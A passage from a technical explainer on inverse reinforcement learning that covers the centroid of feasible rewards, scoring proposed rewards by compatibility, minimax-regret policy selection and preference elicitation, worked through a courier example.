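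For an optimal demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state, the centroid assigns that action a reward of 1 and every other action a reward of 0. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, each action's reward under the centroid is the logarithm of its probability, up to scale.

For an optimal demonstrator, the learner can often find the centroid exactly from a modest amount of data. If the demonstrator visits 50 states and each appears in at least 10% of trajectories, about 70 trajectories are enough to find it exactly with 95% probability. The proof requires each trajectory to have at least as many steps as the environment has states.

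In the original environment, a policy trained on the centroid is also optimal under the true reward if the learner's model of the demonstrator is correct. In a new environment, the only guarantee is low regret on average. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a 100-cell grid in which the demonstrator moved right for a few steps and then stopped. They then reversed the controls so that "right" moved the agent left. The policy trained on the centroid tried to repeat the demonstrated actions, which would be a mistake if the demonstrator had wanted to reach a particular cell.

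The formulas cover only demonstrations. A failure constraint that removes part of the set moves its centroid, so the learner would have to estimate the new centroid by random sampling. The method also works only in environments small enough for every state to be listed.

### Testing a proposed reward

Reward compatibility addresses the separate problem of judging a reward that someone has already proposed. For an optimal demonstrator, Lazzati and colleagues score the proposed reward by the demonstrator's loss under it. In their example, an optimal demonstrator chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. Two proposed rewards both give the cake 1 and the soup 0, but the first gives the muffin 0.99 and the second gives it 0. Neither reward is in the feasible set, but the first has a score of 0.01 and the second a score of 1.

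The learner accepts any reward whose estimated score is at or below a threshold. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true score. A threshold of Δ + ε then guarantees that the learner accepts every reward with a true score of at most Δ and none with a true score above Δ + 2ε. Lowering the threshold to Δ − ε guarantees instead that it accepts no reward with a true score above Δ, but it may reject some with true scores of at most Δ.

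When rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, the amount of exploration needed to estimate the scores grows roughly as d² and doesn't depend on the number of states.

But a good score doesn't guarantee a good policy. If the true reward is 1 for the muffin and 0 for everything else, a policy trained on the proposed reward, which has a score of 0.01, chooses the cake and gets 0 instead of 1. Another reward, with 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the soup and 0 for the cake, has the same score, but a policy trained on it would choose the soup. The score measures how well a reward explains the demonstrator's choice, and a reward with even a tiny error can rank another option first.

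The same idea could apply to failures, by scoring a reward function on how far it places a failure above the corresponding success. This would be more tolerant than a hard constraint, but the learner would still need to check the trained policy separately.

### Preparing for the worst case

The policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest has the strongest guarantee. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) gives a method for finding it when the feasible rewards form a bounded polytope. If this policy's largest regret is 2.1, no other policy can beat it by more than 2.1 under any reward in the set.

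Their algorithm keeps a list of rewards and alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy whose largest regret over the rewards on the list is smallest.
2. Search the whole set for the reward that gives this policy the most regret, and add it to the list.

The algorithm stops when the search finds nothing that gives the current policy more regret than what is already on the list. For the courier, suppose the list starts with a vase cost of 1. The best policy then always takes (8, 2). The search finds that a cost of 6 would give this policy a regret of 7, so 6 is added to the list. The best policy for both costs takes (8, 2) on 30% of days, with a regret of 2.1 at either cost. No cost between 1 and 6 gives this policy more regret, so the algorithm stops.

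Finding the policy is an ordinary linear program, but searching for the worst reward is much harder because it needs a binary variable for every state-action pair. Regan and Boutilier also tried a faster version that lets these variables take fractional values. It worked well in their experiments, but it can underestimate the largest regret, so its answer is not a guaranteed upper bound.

An older rule maximises the lowest value a policy could have. Regan and Boutilier argue that this is too conservative, because it ignores how well other policies could have done under the same reward. In the courier example, the rule picks E every day because (8, 2) could be worth −4. It would still pick E if the new route delivered 14 packages instead of eight, although that route would be worth 12 if the reward subtracted one package per vase and only 1 less than E if it subtracted six.

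Minimising the largest regret can also be too conservative, since it counts a far-fetched reward as much as a plausible one. The criterion needs a limit on the size of rewards. Without one, multiplying a reward by 1,000 multiplies the regret by 1,000, so a policy has no finite guarantee if it is suboptimal for any reward in the set. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the choice of limit may bias the result in ways that are not well understood. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the same criterion to a finite list of environments that may differ in their rewards, transition probabilities and starting states.

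Checking a policy is easier than finding the best one. Lazzati and Metelli's paper on robustness gives an algorithm that estimates how much better one policy is than another. The algorithm accepts suboptimality bounds and comparisons between trajectories or policies, so it can use failure constraints directly. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value between the two policies across the rewards in the set, and reports the midpoint.

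They tested it on a simulated road with three kinds of object, using one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons. The true difference between the two policies was 0.39, and the feedback was consistent with anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Predicting the midpoint, 0.20, limits the error to at most 0.82, while predicting from an arbitrary reward in the set could give an error of up to 1.64. The range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback were not enough to determine which policy was better. A learner could run the same check before replacing a known success with a newly trained policy.

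When the largest regret is too high, more feedback can reduce it. Regan and Boutilier use the worst-case calculation to choose questions for the user, such as whether a particular reward is at least some amount. For the courier, the best question is whether a vase outweighs 2.5 packages, or equivalently whether (8, 2) is worse than E. Either answer, if correct, reduces the largest regret from 2.1 to zero.

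A wrong answer would also appear to reduce the largest regret to zero, because the calculation covers only the rewards still in the set. Suppose the dispatcher has mislabelled (8, 1), so the learner believes a vase is worth between five and six packages. If the courier then has to choose between E and (8, 1), E is the recommended choice, with a calculated largest regret of zero. But if the vase's true value is four packages, the courier loses 1 each time it chooses E.
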